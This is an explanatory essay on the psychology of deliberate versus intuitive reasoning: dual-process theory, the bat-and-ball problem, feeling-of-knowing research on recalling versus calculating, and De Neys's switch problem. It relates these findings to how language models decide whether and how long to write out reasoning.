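# When people reason deliberately, and whether it informs the design of thinking modes in language models

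## Retrieval, deliberation and thinking modes: the basic terms

People answer some questions straight from memory and work others out in steps. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1970s, mostly through dual-process theory, which holds that human thinking comes in two kinds, one quick and easy and the other slow and laborious. A similar distinction applies to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which can reply at once or write out their reasoning first. Somebody or something has to decide whether a model reasons first and for how long. Whether the psychology can help with that decision depends partly on whether the two fields mean the same thing by "thinking", so the terms need careful definition.

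Retrieval is answering directly from memory, with no intermediate steps, as when an adult is asked for the capital of France and recalls Paris. Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that holds intermediate results in working memory, the small short-term store in which people keep things in mind while they use them. Multiplying 17 × 24, an example from Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, takes deliberation. People immediately recognize it as a multiplication and have a vague sense of how large the result must be, but to reach 408, most compute 17 × 20 = 340, remember it, compute 17 × 4 = 68, and add the two.

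Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, drew the same contrast between recognising one's maths teacher at the classroom door and finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. People recognise the teacher whether or not they are alert or motivated. To find the root (138.43), they need a learned procedure and the willingness to carry it out, and no number comes to mind beforehand.

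### The bat-and-ball problem

In these examples, people either remember the answer or nothing comes to mind. Questions that bring a wrong answer to mind are trickier. The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem, which Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in a 2002 chapter. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x is 0.05, or 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that people make this error because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer.

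Frederick included the problem in a three-question Cognitive Reflection Test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none of the three right, and 17% got all of them. He had indirect but good evidence that 10 cents comes to mind first. Most of the wrong answers were 10 cents. People who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and he never saw the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do much better when the numbers don't split as neatly, as when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

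Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported 59 new studies of the bat-and-ball problem in 2023. Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist who reviewed them in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes that close to half of the online participants kept answering 10 cents after being told it was wrong. Meyer described another of the experiments, in which the prices were a hundred times larger, in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. Most people concluded that the bat cost $100 and the ball $10. When asked whether those two prices differ by $100, three-quarters of this group tried to argue that they do. Hardly anyone made that mistake when the experimenters had supplied the two prices. Apparently, reaching a wrong answer can make people worse at checking it.

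### Two types of thinking

The theory behind these examples came from a different puzzle. Peter Wason, a British psychologist, showed people four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with an A has a 3 on its back. The right choice is A and 7, since only an A without a 3 could break the rule. About one person in ten chooses correctly. Most pick A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, and then defend the choice in logical terms as though they had reasoned their way to it. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that one kind of process selected the cards and another supplied the reasons. In *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Evans traced the first dual-process theory of reasoning to Wason's experiments and complained that Wason had received too little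 credit for it.

Similar theories then multiplied. Steven Sloman distinguished associative from rule-based thinking in 1996. Other psychologists wrote of automatic and controlled processes, or experiential and rational ones, and Evans (2008) compared the labels in a table. Keith Stanovich had tried to standardize the terms in 1999 with the neutral names System 1 and System 2, which he and Richard West used again in a 2000 article. Kahneman used the names in his book, and most people outside psychology who know the theory know his version.

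Tables of paired attributes gave readers the impression that System 1 is always fast, unconscious and error-prone, and System 2 always slow, conscious and right. Critics pointed out that these attributes often don't occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer observed that six yes-or-no attributes allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory would permit just two. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, conceded much of this and separated the features that define the two kinds of thinking from those that merely tend to accompany them. They also replaced "system" with the older terms Type 1 and Type 2, because the fast kind covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to overlearned habits.

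On their account, Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its triggering stimulus appears, and it makes minimal demands on working memory. Type 2 processing requires working memory and allows what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, in which a person entertains a supposition (suppose the ball cost 10 cents) and follows out its consequences without confusing it with what they believe about the world. They treat the other features in the old tables as correlates of the two types.

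| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows reasoning about imagined situations |
| Features that tend to go along | Fast, nonconscious, parallel, often biased on laboratory problems | Slow, conscious, serial, often correct on laboratory problems |

Speed, consciousness and correctness are all unreliable signs of deliberation. A person can apply a rule in working memory quickly and carelessly. Byrd notes, following Meyer and Frederick, that people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem often know how they got there, most likely by taking $1.00 from $1.10. A chess master's or a nurse's practised hunch can be right, and careful thought can go wrong. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe an experiment on this last kind of error. Participants read about a person who enjoys carpentry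 and mathematical puzzles and who comes from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. The statistically sensible guess is still that the person is a lawyer. In a modified version, the psychologists in the story had first picked two lawyers and two engineers to interview, which makes the 995-to-5 split irrelevant. Many people who had learned to take such numbers into account still used them.

Evans and Stanovich favor a default-interventionist model, in which Type 1 processing supplies an answer and Type 2 processing may then revise it. They object to Sloman's model, in which the two types run in parallel and compete, because the fast process would have to wait for the slow one every time and because working memory is too limited to use on everything. The default-interventionist model leaves open how a mind can know that it needs to deliberate before it has done so. This question is often called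 the switch problem. Some critics reject the two-type division, but they also need to explain what makes people think longer about some questions than others.

### How psychologists detect deliberation

Nobody can observe deliberation directly, and the simplest sign of it is response time. Wim De Neys found that people who commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, answer faster than people who avoid it. But time is a poor guide in individual cases, because a long pause may come from hard thought, slow reading or a wandering mind. Ball and Richardson cite research in which response times on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated only weakly with accuracy, and in which two of the three questions showed no reliable difference in time between correct answers and tempting wrong ones.

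Experimenters can test whether correct answers depend on deliberation by imposing a deadline or by loading working memory, which means making people remember something else while they reason. If correct answers do depend on deliberation, both should make them less common. Much of this research uses syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, 71% of participants accepted the invalid argument that nothing addictive is inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich.

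Under deadlines or memory load, logical accuracy on such problems falls and reliance on belief rises. Evans and Stanovich emphasize the increased reliance on belief. If the interference had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of both belief and logic. De Neys's experiment in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* adds a useful control. Load hurt reasoning when a conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity, but not when belief favored the right answer.

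Both tools are imprecise, though. A generous deadline leaves room for some quick deliberation, a tight one may stop people from finishing the question, and no side task is guaranteed to fill working memory. For the question of when people reason, a bigger problem is that a deadline can show that a right answer required deliberation, but not what makes people start deliberating when nobody is hurrying them.

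The two-response method combines these tools and compares each person's quick first answer with their later one. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, ran a typical version online with 147 French speakers. On a bat-and-ball trial, participants saw the opening sentence for two seconds, then a three-by-three grid containing four dots to memorize, also for two seconds. They then saw the full problem and had eight seconds to choose an answer. After picking the dot pattern from four options, they saw the same problem again and answered with no deadline or memory task. For shorter problems the limit was three or five seconds, which pilot tests had shown to be about the time needed to read and click. The researchers excluded the 5.5% of trials with a late first answer and another 9.6% in which the participant had forgotten the dots.

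On three kinds of problem with a tempting wrong answer, the group that would later receive training got 37.8% right on the first response, given under deadline and load, and 51.5% on the second. The control group got 32.8% and 42.8%. Time to think helped a little, but on roughly half of all trials people were wrong both times. They weren't simply guessing, since accuracy was around 90% on matched problems without the trap. The training group then received a few short explanations of the correct solutions, and accuracy on its first responses, still under deadline and load, rose to 82.8%. Within an hour, reasoning that had required deliberation became almost automatic, which fits Evans and Stanovich's remark that rules can become Type 1 through practice.

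Researchers disagree about how to interpret a correct first response. Bence Bago and De Neys, in *The Smart System 1* (2019), used the method in seven studies to argue that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem often do so intuitively, with no wrong answer to correct. Meyer is sceptical because participants in that research solved many variants of one problem, and many of the "intuitive" solutions came on later trials, when a person may simply have been reapplying a trick worked out a few minutes earlier. In Byrd's recordings of people thinking aloud, the share of correct answers given without reflection ranged from 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end. Familiarity with the problem also complicates interpretation, since 95 of Franiatte and colleagues' 147 participants had seen it before, although excluding them did not change the conclusions.

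Another weakness of the method, which more careful trials would not fix, is that it gives everyone a second look. How people use it is informative, but it is poor evidence of whether they would have taken a second look unprompted. Thinking aloud is less intrusive in this respect, and it did not disturb performance in the experiments that Ball and Richardson review. However, it captures only what people can put into words, and Wason's card-selection task gives reason to doubt the explanations people give for their answers.

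### How a language model answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, it runs the whole sequence so far through a neural network. Each run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

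Each pass goes through the same stack of layers, whatever the question. One pass is enough to name the capital of France, because training has stored the association in the network's numerical weights, and the first pass after the question produces "Paris". This is the closest thing a model has to retrieval. Answering 17 × 24 directly is harder, because the network must get from the question to the leading digit of 408 in a single pass, without writing down the partial products 340 and 68.

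A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so all later steps can use the partial results it has written down. On the bat-and-ball problem, the model can write out the equation, solve it, and check that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10 before answering. Writing more tokens is also the simplest way for a model to use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

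Users first obtained chains of thought by asking models to work step by step. Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever kinds of text led to correct final answers. The tokens in the chain are called reasoning tokens, and researchers often count them as a measure of effort. They take time and cost money to generate, so always reasoning at length is unattractive. A thinking mode is a setting or a learned behaviour that determines whether and how long a model reasons before answering, and an effort setting lets the user adjust the amount of reasoning. Products differ in how much of the choice they leave to the model.

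Writers have applied the psychological terms to these inventions somewhat loosely. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioners' handbook, calls all token-by-token language models System 2 machines and reserves "System 1" for small, specialised models that return a decision in one pass or a few, typically within 10 to 70 milliseconds. This sorts models by speed and by whether they work serially, which Evans and Stanovich treat as only correlates of the distinction between the two kinds of thinking. A language model that replies "Paris" also produces its answer token by token, but it deliberates about as little as the person who gave the same answer.

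## Deciding whether to recall an answer or work it out

The default-interventionist model begins with an answer that has already come to mind. But people often first choose whether to search memory at all or go straight to a method that will produce the answer. A child adding 9 and 6 can recall 15 or count up to it. Someone phoning a friend can try to remember the number or look it up. Psychologists long assumed that people search memory first and use a method only when the search fails. Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was among the first to collect evidence against this view. Her laboratory lists the experiments, which date back to 1982, in *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*.

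Reder proposed that before people search their memory, they decide whether to recall an answer or work it out, based on a feeling of knowing, a quick sense that the answer is somewhere in memory. Other psychologists use the term for people's feeling, after a failed search, that they would still recognize the answer. Estimating whether recall will work may at first seem wasteful, since trying to remember takes only a second or so.

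### Retrieve or calculate

Arithmetic is useful for studying the choice between recalling and calculating because most adults have to calculate 23 × 27 at first but remember the answer after enough repetitions. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, trained people on two-digit problems like this one, showing some often and others rarely. When a problem appeared, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose "retrieve" or "calculate". Choosing "retrieve" gave them 1.4 seconds to begin answering, which is too short to work out the product, and choosing "calculate" gave them 20 seconds.

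Without an incentive to retrieve, people would always calculate because it is safer, so the experimenters rewarded correct, on-time retrieval much more than calculation. In two later studies that used the same task, a correct, on-time retrieval earned 50 points and a correct, on-time calculation earned 5. A correct answer that missed one of the deadlines earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

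Reder and Ritter's first experiment mixed multiplication with addition. Addition was so easy that many people pressed "retrieve" every time and tried to add the numbers before the deadline, so the second experiment replaced it with an invented operation, sharp (#). To solve 52 # 34, one adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8), adds the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two sums and then multiplies by 3. That makes 144, and the answer is the last two digits, 44. Participants practised 18 problems over 200 trials, half of them multiplications and half sharps.

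When participants pressed "retrieve" they could usually produce the answer, and when they pressed "calculate" they usually could not have. But the experimenters also included problems in which a practised pair of numbers appeared with the other operator, so someone who had seen 23 × 27 many times would now see 23 # 27. Participants pressed "retrieve" as often for these problems as for the practised originals, even though they had never seen them and could not know the answers. Their choices depended on how often they had seen the two numbers together, which predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did.

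People seem to decide whether to recall an answer or work it out even without a button to press. In 1987, Reder timed people who simply answered questions and people who first reported a strategy. Simply answering took as long as reporting the strategy and then answering, as we would expect if people were already making the choice silently.

### Ruling out a half-remembered answer

The results on the trick problems have another possible explanation. A person who glances at 23 # 27 may take it for 23 × 27, begin to recall the answer to that, and press "retrieve" because of it. In that case people would still be searching memory first. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment designed to separate the familiarity of a problem from the strength of any answer. A quarter of the 252 trials used problems that participants seldom had the chance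 to solve. Five times out of seven, the screen went blank as soon as the person chose a button, and the next problem followed. These problems became familiar without participants learning their answers well.

Participants knew the answers to about 10% of these problems, against 26% of the ordinary ones. Yet the researchers found no difference between the two types in how often people chose "retrieve" when they had spent equal time looking at the problems. Each additional viewing of a problem made people more likely to choose "retrieve" but did not make their later answers faster, which it should have done if it were strengthening their memory of the answer. This is good evidence that people were responding to their familiarity with the question. They also wrongly chose "retrieve" on 20% of the multiplications and 28% of the sharps that they could not answer in time.

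The same team tested whether the effect lasts. Participants practised 16 problems on one day and returned 24 hours later to learn new ones, with operator-switched versions of the old problems mixed in. The results were weaker. People chose "retrieve" more often for problems they had seen more often the day before, but the differences were not statistically significant until the researchers removed seven people who almost always or almost never chose "retrieve", and even then they were marginal (p < .06). A separate analysis gave firmer support, finding that people tended to choose "retrieve" for switched versions of the problems for which they had favoured it on the first day, whether or not they had actually recalled the answers.

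### A model of the choice

Schunn and colleagues built a computer model, called SAC (source of activation confusion), of how people decide whether to recall an answer or work it out. It is a network whose nodes stand for numbers, operators, whole problems and answers. The node for 23 links to every problem containing 23, and each problem links to its answer.

Every problem node has a resting strength B, which depends on how often and how recently the person has seen the problem:

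B = c Σ tᵢ^(−d)

Here tᵢ is the number of trials since the i-th time the problem appeared, c is 5 and d is 0.175. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows. A single presentation adds 5 units on the next trial, about 3.3 after ten trials, and about 1.1 after 4,800 trials, which the researchers treat as a day.

When a problem appears, the nodes for its two numbers and its operator each receive 50 units of activation, a temporary boost on top of resting strength. Each node divides its activation among the problems linked to it, in proportion to the strength of the links. For example, a node with links of strength 1, 2 and 3 sends a sixth, a third and half of its activation along them. The number 23 appears in only a couple of problems, so each gets a large share of its activation, while the multiplication sign appears in half the problems in the experiment and gives each very little.

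The most active problem node then determines the choice. If its activation is A, the probability of choosing "retrieve" is

P = N[(A − T)/σ]

where N gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value, σ is 45, and T is a threshold that differs from person to person. Someone with a threshold of 130 would choose "retrieve" half the time when A is 130, 84% of the time when it is 175, and 16% when it is 85. After the trial, the model strengthens the links it has just used and weakens the others. It also removes 80% of each node's temporary activation, so that a node with a resting strength of 20 that had risen to 60 falls back to 28.

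In the model, activation reaches the node for the problem before the node for the answer, which is one link further on. The feeling of knowing is thus a by-product of reading the question, so estimating first whether one knows the answer takes no extra work. The model also explains the trick problems. Replacing × with # changes only the small share of activation that comes from the operator, so 23 # 27 activates the node for 23 × 27 almost fully.

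SAC accounted for 85% of the variance in individuals' choices in Reder and Ritter's data. Much of that reflects how willing each person was to gamble, since a version that kept each person's threshold but shuffled the order of the trials still accounted for 54%. More impressively, the model accounted for 69% in the new experiment with its other settings unchanged. Eight of the 58 people modelled almost never chose "retrieve" for one of the two operators, evidently following a policy that overrode familiarity. The researchers gave the model a special rule for these people, and suggest that they may not have cared to memorize answers to a made-up operation.

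In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) looked for the feeling of knowing in the brain by repeating the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. They had usable data from 19 people, who told answers they knew from answers they didn't about as well as Reder and Ritter's participants had. Within about 200 milliseconds of a problem's appearance, long before anyone pressed a button, a signal over the front of the head was larger on trials that ended in a correct retrieval than on trials where people calculated the answer to a similarly familiar problem. The researchers suggest that the signal reflects how easily people perceive the problem.

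The comparison is a little loose, because "similarly familiar" covered anything from 11 to 20 presentations, and each person contributed only about seven correct retrievals on average. When people chose "retrieve" and then failed, the signal looked no different from the one on calculation trials, so it matched what they knew more closely than their choices did. If a false sense of familiarity had led to those choices, it might have shown up in the signal. Paynter and colleagues suspect that the generous payoff tempted people to choose "retrieve" when they had little feeling of knowing.

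### How familiarity misleads

Familiarity is a useful guide to whether you know an answer, because people have usually met the questions they can answer. But anything that makes a question look familiar can make people feel they know the answer when they don't. AFT's *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't* describes an experiment by Reder in which people saw a set of words and then some trivia questions, such as what golfers call a score of one under par on a hole. If a question contained words from the earlier task, people tended to think they knew the answer, whether or not they did. Their quick judgements about the other questions were fairly accurate.

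Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found much the same after recall had failed. When people had already seen the cue word of a pair, they felt surer that they knew its partner but were no better at recalling it. Improving recall of the partner did not change the feeling. The separation was less clear with general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to either the cue or the answer strengthened the feeling.

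Those mixed results suggest that people use more than one kind of evidence. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, argue that familiarity acts early and determines whether a person searches memory. During the search, the person also relies on how much comes to mind, such as a first letter or a few related names. In their experiments, the amount that came to mind affected people's feeling of knowing the answer mostly when the question was familiar, and this pattern appeared only when people had time before judging.

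Fragments can also mislead, since people can't directly tell the right ones from the wrong ones. When the researchers asked Israeli participants which American state Yale University is in, nobody knew, but 42% gave an answer, naming nine states between them. Many of those who gave no answer still felt strongly that they knew it. On this account, a person can start searching because a question looks familiar and keep searching because wrong answers keep coming to mind.

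### Practice and the race between memory and method

Gordon Logan's theory of how laborious tasks become automatic has no early decision between recalling an answer and working it out. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) assumes that attending to something always stores it in memory, that attending to it again always retrieves what is stored about it, and that each encounter leaves a separate record, or instance. A beginner has only a general method, which Logan calls an algorithm. With practice, instances accumulate. Each time the task comes up, the algorithm and the retrieval of every instance start at once, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

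Retrieval gets faster in this theory even though no single instance does. If one instance takes 400 milliseconds on average to come to mind, sometimes more and sometimes less, then the quickest of twenty will usually arrive well before 400. Each further instance helps less than the one before, because it becomes harder to beat the fastest so far. Logan proved that the resulting improvement follows the curve that psychologists find for almost every practised skill:

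RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the time taken after N rounds of practice, a is the fastest time possible, b is the most time a beginner can save, and c is the rate of learning. If c is 0.3, about the value he obtained for simulated memory retrieval, each doubling of practice cuts the time above the minimum by about 19%.

Logan simulated races in which the algorithm took 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds on average and a single retrieval took 400 or 500. At first the algorithm was often faster, but it won only 21% of the races by the 16th presentation and 16% by the 32nd. Psychologists have since extended the idea to reading and typing, and *Motor control for instance* extends it to bodily movement.

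Logan's theory explains well why people stop calculating, but it does not fit Reder's trick problems. Nobody had stored an answer to 23 # 27, so no instance of it could enter the race, and by Schunn and colleagues' reasoning no one should have tried to retrieve one. Under Logan's theory, participants also could not have been ignoring the operator, because they would have started calculating at once and needed the operator to do so. The rarely answered problems raise the same difficulty, because a blank screen left participants with no answer to store.

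Logan can reply that his theory concerns how long people take to answer, and that Reder's participants had to declare a strategy under a tight deadline. He also allows that people may at some point decide to trust memory and abandon the algorithm, but he doesn't say how they decide. They could rely on a feeling of knowing, so the theories may be more compatible than Logan and Reder suggest. The two still disagree about whether people can read a question without searching memory for its answer.

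### Why "six + seven" is harder to recall than "6 + 7"

Practice alone does not determine whether adults recall a simple sum or work it out. *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) reports that Canadian university students work out up to 40% of basic additions, for instance by solving 5 + 3 as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1. They do so more often when the numbers are large, and much more often when the sum is written in words. *Mental Arithmetic Processes* likewise reports that changing how the numbers were written moved people from recalling answers to working them out, particularly for large problems.

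The change of format is puzzling because "six + seven" and "6 + 7" have the same answer, which people presumably store only once. Metcalfe suspected that people see sums in words so rarely that they look unfamiliar, which discourages people from trying to recall the answer. He had participants practise some sums in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", and then gave them new sums made from the same words, such as "four + six". Participants then reported recalling the answers to the new sums more often, although, as with Reder's trick problems, they had practised only the parts of the questions and not the answers.

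Whether people recall an answer or work it out probably depends on more than how familiar the problem looks. Metcalfe also found that hearing a problem spoken encouraged people to work out additions but to recall multiplications, perhaps because children learn multiplication tables by reciting them.

Unfamiliar symbols also make answers harder to work out. In 2018 Reder's group at Carnegie Mellon University trained people for nine hours on Chinese characters they had never seen, showing some more often than others, and then had them solve algebra problems in which the characters stood for numbers. People were faster and more accurate with the characters they knew better, especially on problems that relied heavily on working memory. Unfamiliar notation therefore discourages people from recalling an answer when working it out is hardest.

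All these percentages come from people's own reports of how they solved the problems, which may be wrong. Some researchers believe that adults still solve very small sums by counting, but too fast to notice. Catherine Thevenot and colleagues tried to avoid self-reports by testing whether people still remembered the numbers in a problem after solving it, on the theory that calculating would weaken that memory and recalling the answer would not. Metcalfe showed that part of the effect came from switching between arithmetic and a memory test, and that the method missed at least one factor known to affect strategy. The 40% figure is best read as an estimate of how often people notice themselves calculating.

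### Choosing among several methods

Many problems can be solved in more ways than recall and a single procedure. Someone checking whether 7 × 3 = 24 can recall 21 and compare, or can notice that two odd numbers never have an even product and reject the equation without finding the right answer. If one of the numbers is five, they can reject any answer that doesn't end in 0 or 5. Patrick Lemaire and Reder studied these shortcuts in 1999, and Paynter and colleagues cite their study as evidence that people adapt their strategies to the problem without being aware of it.

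Robert Siegler, who studied how children learn arithmetic, proposed in the 1980s that people try memory first. If an answer comes to mind strongly enough within a certain time, they give it, and if not, they use a slower method such as counting. In his later models, developed with Eric Jenkins and Christopher Shipley, people can choose any method first, depending on how well it has worked for them before. A child who keeps getting the right answer by counting on from the larger number will use that method more.

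Schunn and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which each person's readiness to retrieve rose steadily over the session as retrieval succeeded more often. It accounted for 71% of the variance in Reder and Ritter's data, compared with SAC's 85%, and it could not explain why people's choices depended on how familiar a trick problem was. Because the team tested their own simplified version, the comparison does not show how Siegler's full models would have performed. The results do suggest that a record of success matters a good deal, but they show that it is not enough by itself.

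Reder allows for both influences, distinguishing features of the question, such as its familiarity, from everything outside it, such as which method has been working lately. In 1987 she had people answer questions either by recalling the relevant fact or by judging what was plausible, and varied how often each strategy succeeded. People quickly shifted toward whichever was working better, without noticing that the success rates had changed or even that they had been using two strategies. Rules of thumb also play a part. Adults answer n × 0 equally quickly whatever n is, apparently because they apply a rule instead of recalling each fact separately. Theories in which people weigh the time and effort of thinking against its benefits treat all these influences as parts of one calculation, but the results of the arithmetic experiments can be explained without assuming one.

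### Does having several methods slow people down?

On the bat-and-ball problem a person may waver between two answers, 10 cents and 5 cents, whereas someone who could either recall 9 + 6 or count it out will get 15 both ways. Choosing between the two methods could still take time, and theories disagree about how much. In Logan's theory, having a second method adds no time and may save some, because the person answers as soon as the faster method finishes. If people always try memory first, as Siegler originally proposed, every calculation should also include the time spent on a failed memory search. If they choose by familiarity, they should spend a little time choosing on every problem, whichever method they end up using.

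The measured times suggest that choosing a method takes little time. Schunn and colleagues' participants took about 0.65 seconds on average to choose in the first experiment, and about half a second by the second day of the other. Calculating then took them roughly 6 to 9 seconds. They chose "calculate" only slightly more slowly than "retrieve" in the first experiment, and slightly faster on the second day of the other, so almost all of the extra time on calculated problems came from the arithmetic. Participants missed the 850-millisecond deadline for choosing mainly at the start of the first experiment, when every problem was new and only calculating could work, so most of the misses can't have happened because the two methods were closely matched.

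The deadline limits this evidence because it stopped people from hesitating for long, even if they were inclined to. The choice was also very simple, between two known methods on a problem a few symbols long. Someone proving a theorem may deliberate for an hour about which approach to try. For short, repetitive questions, though, people seem to start thinking slowly because a question looks unfamiliar, and having another method available seems to add little to the delay.

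## Conflict between intuitions and the feeling of being unsure

Unfamiliarity can't explain why some people think again before answering 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, because the problem looks familiar and an answer comes to mind at once. Something must make them doubt the answer they already have. The default-interventionist model, in which deliberation may revise a fast first answer, doesn't specify what causes this doubt. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argued that traditional dual-process theories cannot explain it without contradicting themselves, and he proposed a model that could. The journal printed 34 commentaries with the article, some from psychologists who thought they had already explained it.

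### The switch problem

In two situations it is easy to see why people start deliberating. Sometimes nothing comes to mind, as with 23 × 27 for most adults. At other times somebody corrects them. De Neys imagines an employee who hears that a new colleague is called Sue, expects a woman, and then learns from an officemate that Sue is a man. The surprise is reason enough to wonder whether one misheard. The hard case is a tempting wrong answer that nobody corrects. For that case, the argument runs roughly as follows:

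1. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people can't do it for every question.
2. Something in the mind must therefore determine, question by question, whether to deliberate.
3. To do this reliably, it must register when the fast answer conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give.
4. On problems like the bat and ball, only deliberation can produce that other answer.
5. So the mind must deliberate on a question before it can tell whether the question needs deliberation.

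The conclusion defeats the purpose of having a fast way of thinking. De Neys calls the fourth premise exclusivity and blames it for the failure of five older answers to the switch problem.

Kahneman, and Stanovich and West, proposed that System 2 monitors System 1 and steps in when the fast answer conflicts with System 2's own considerations. But in the bat-and-ball problem, System 2 can detect that the intuitive answer, 10 cents, conflicts with the correct answer, 5 cents, only if it has already worked out the correct one, so it must be running before it can detect the conflict that is supposed to make it step in.

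In a milder version, System 2 checks every fast answer with little effort and thinks harder only when something seems wrong. De Neys once held this view but now thinks it faces a dilemma. If light checking is enough to produce the 5-cent answer, hard thinking was never necessary, and people with little working memory should solve the problem as easily as anyone else. If it isn't enough, System 2 has nothing to compare 10 cents with.

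Evans suggested in 2009 that a third, automatic kind of process might compare the outputs of System 1 and System 2. System 2 would then not have to make the comparison, but it would still have to produce an output first.

Sloman's parallel model avoids the switch by running both systems from the start. De Neys objects to it for much the same reasons as Evans and Stanovich do, and adds that if the fast answer didn't wait for the slow one, it would go unchecked. A defender of the model could propose that System 2 shuts down when it isn't needed, or stops after a partial calculation. But shutting it down would require a switch, and a partial calculation is again low-effort checking.

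The last option is that people never switch to deliberation on their own. They keep whatever answer comes to mind and deliberate only when none does or when someone tells them to. De Neys grants that this view is consistent, but it doesn't account for the people who get such problems right. Some of Frederick's participants wrote 10 cents in the margin and then crossed it out unprompted.

De Neys's argument works against any theory that keeps both the third and fourth premises. He gives up exclusivity, but one could instead give up the third premise, because a person might judge an answer doubtful from a rough sign, such as how slowly it came to mind, without having another answer to compare it with. Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan who raised the switch problem in 2009, based her theory on such a sign.

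### Intuitions with strengths

In De Neys's model, System 1 can produce both the correct answer and the tempting wrong one. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and you can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble among 10 or a large tray with 9 among 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. De Neys thinks that most adults also have a quick sense that the small tray is better, because they practised fractions at school until comparing ratios took little effort.

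Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on how firmly practice has tied the answer to some feature of the problem. System 1 continuously and effortlessly compares the strengths of the two intuitions, I₁ and I₂, which gives a level of uncertainty:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Uncertainty (U) is higher when the competing intuitions are closer in strength. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below. De Neys compares this to choosing a dessert. Someone who loves ice cream and dislikes cupcakes picks at once, while someone who likes both equally has to think.

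The table shows some cases with a threshold of 0.7. The last column uses a variant De Neys tentatively suggests, which also multiplies the result by the strengths of the two intuitions: U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂.

| What comes to mind | I₁ | I₂ | U | Deliberation at 0.7? | U in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong answer and a weak rival | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No | 0.12 |
| Two strong answers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.50 |
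| Two very weak answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes | 0.01 |
| One strong answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| One weak answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |

The first row could describe someone who says 10 cents with an inkling that it is wrong. The inkling makes them less sure, but not unsure enough to check. The second row could describe someone with more practice at such puzzles, for whom 5 cents comes to mind almost as strongly as 10 cents.

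Deliberation ends because it changes the strengths. Suppose the second person adds up the prices, gets $1.20, and doubts 10 cents, so that its strength drops from 0.8 to 0.2 while 5 cents stays at 0.7. U falls to 0.5, and the person stops and answers 5 cents. Thinking can also raise uncertainty. If someone looks for a reason to believe the stronger answer and finds none, the two strengths move closer together, and the person thinks for longer. If they find a bad reason, they may strengthen the wrong answer and stop, more confident than before. That would fit the people in Meyer's experiment who insisted that $100 and $10 differ by $100.

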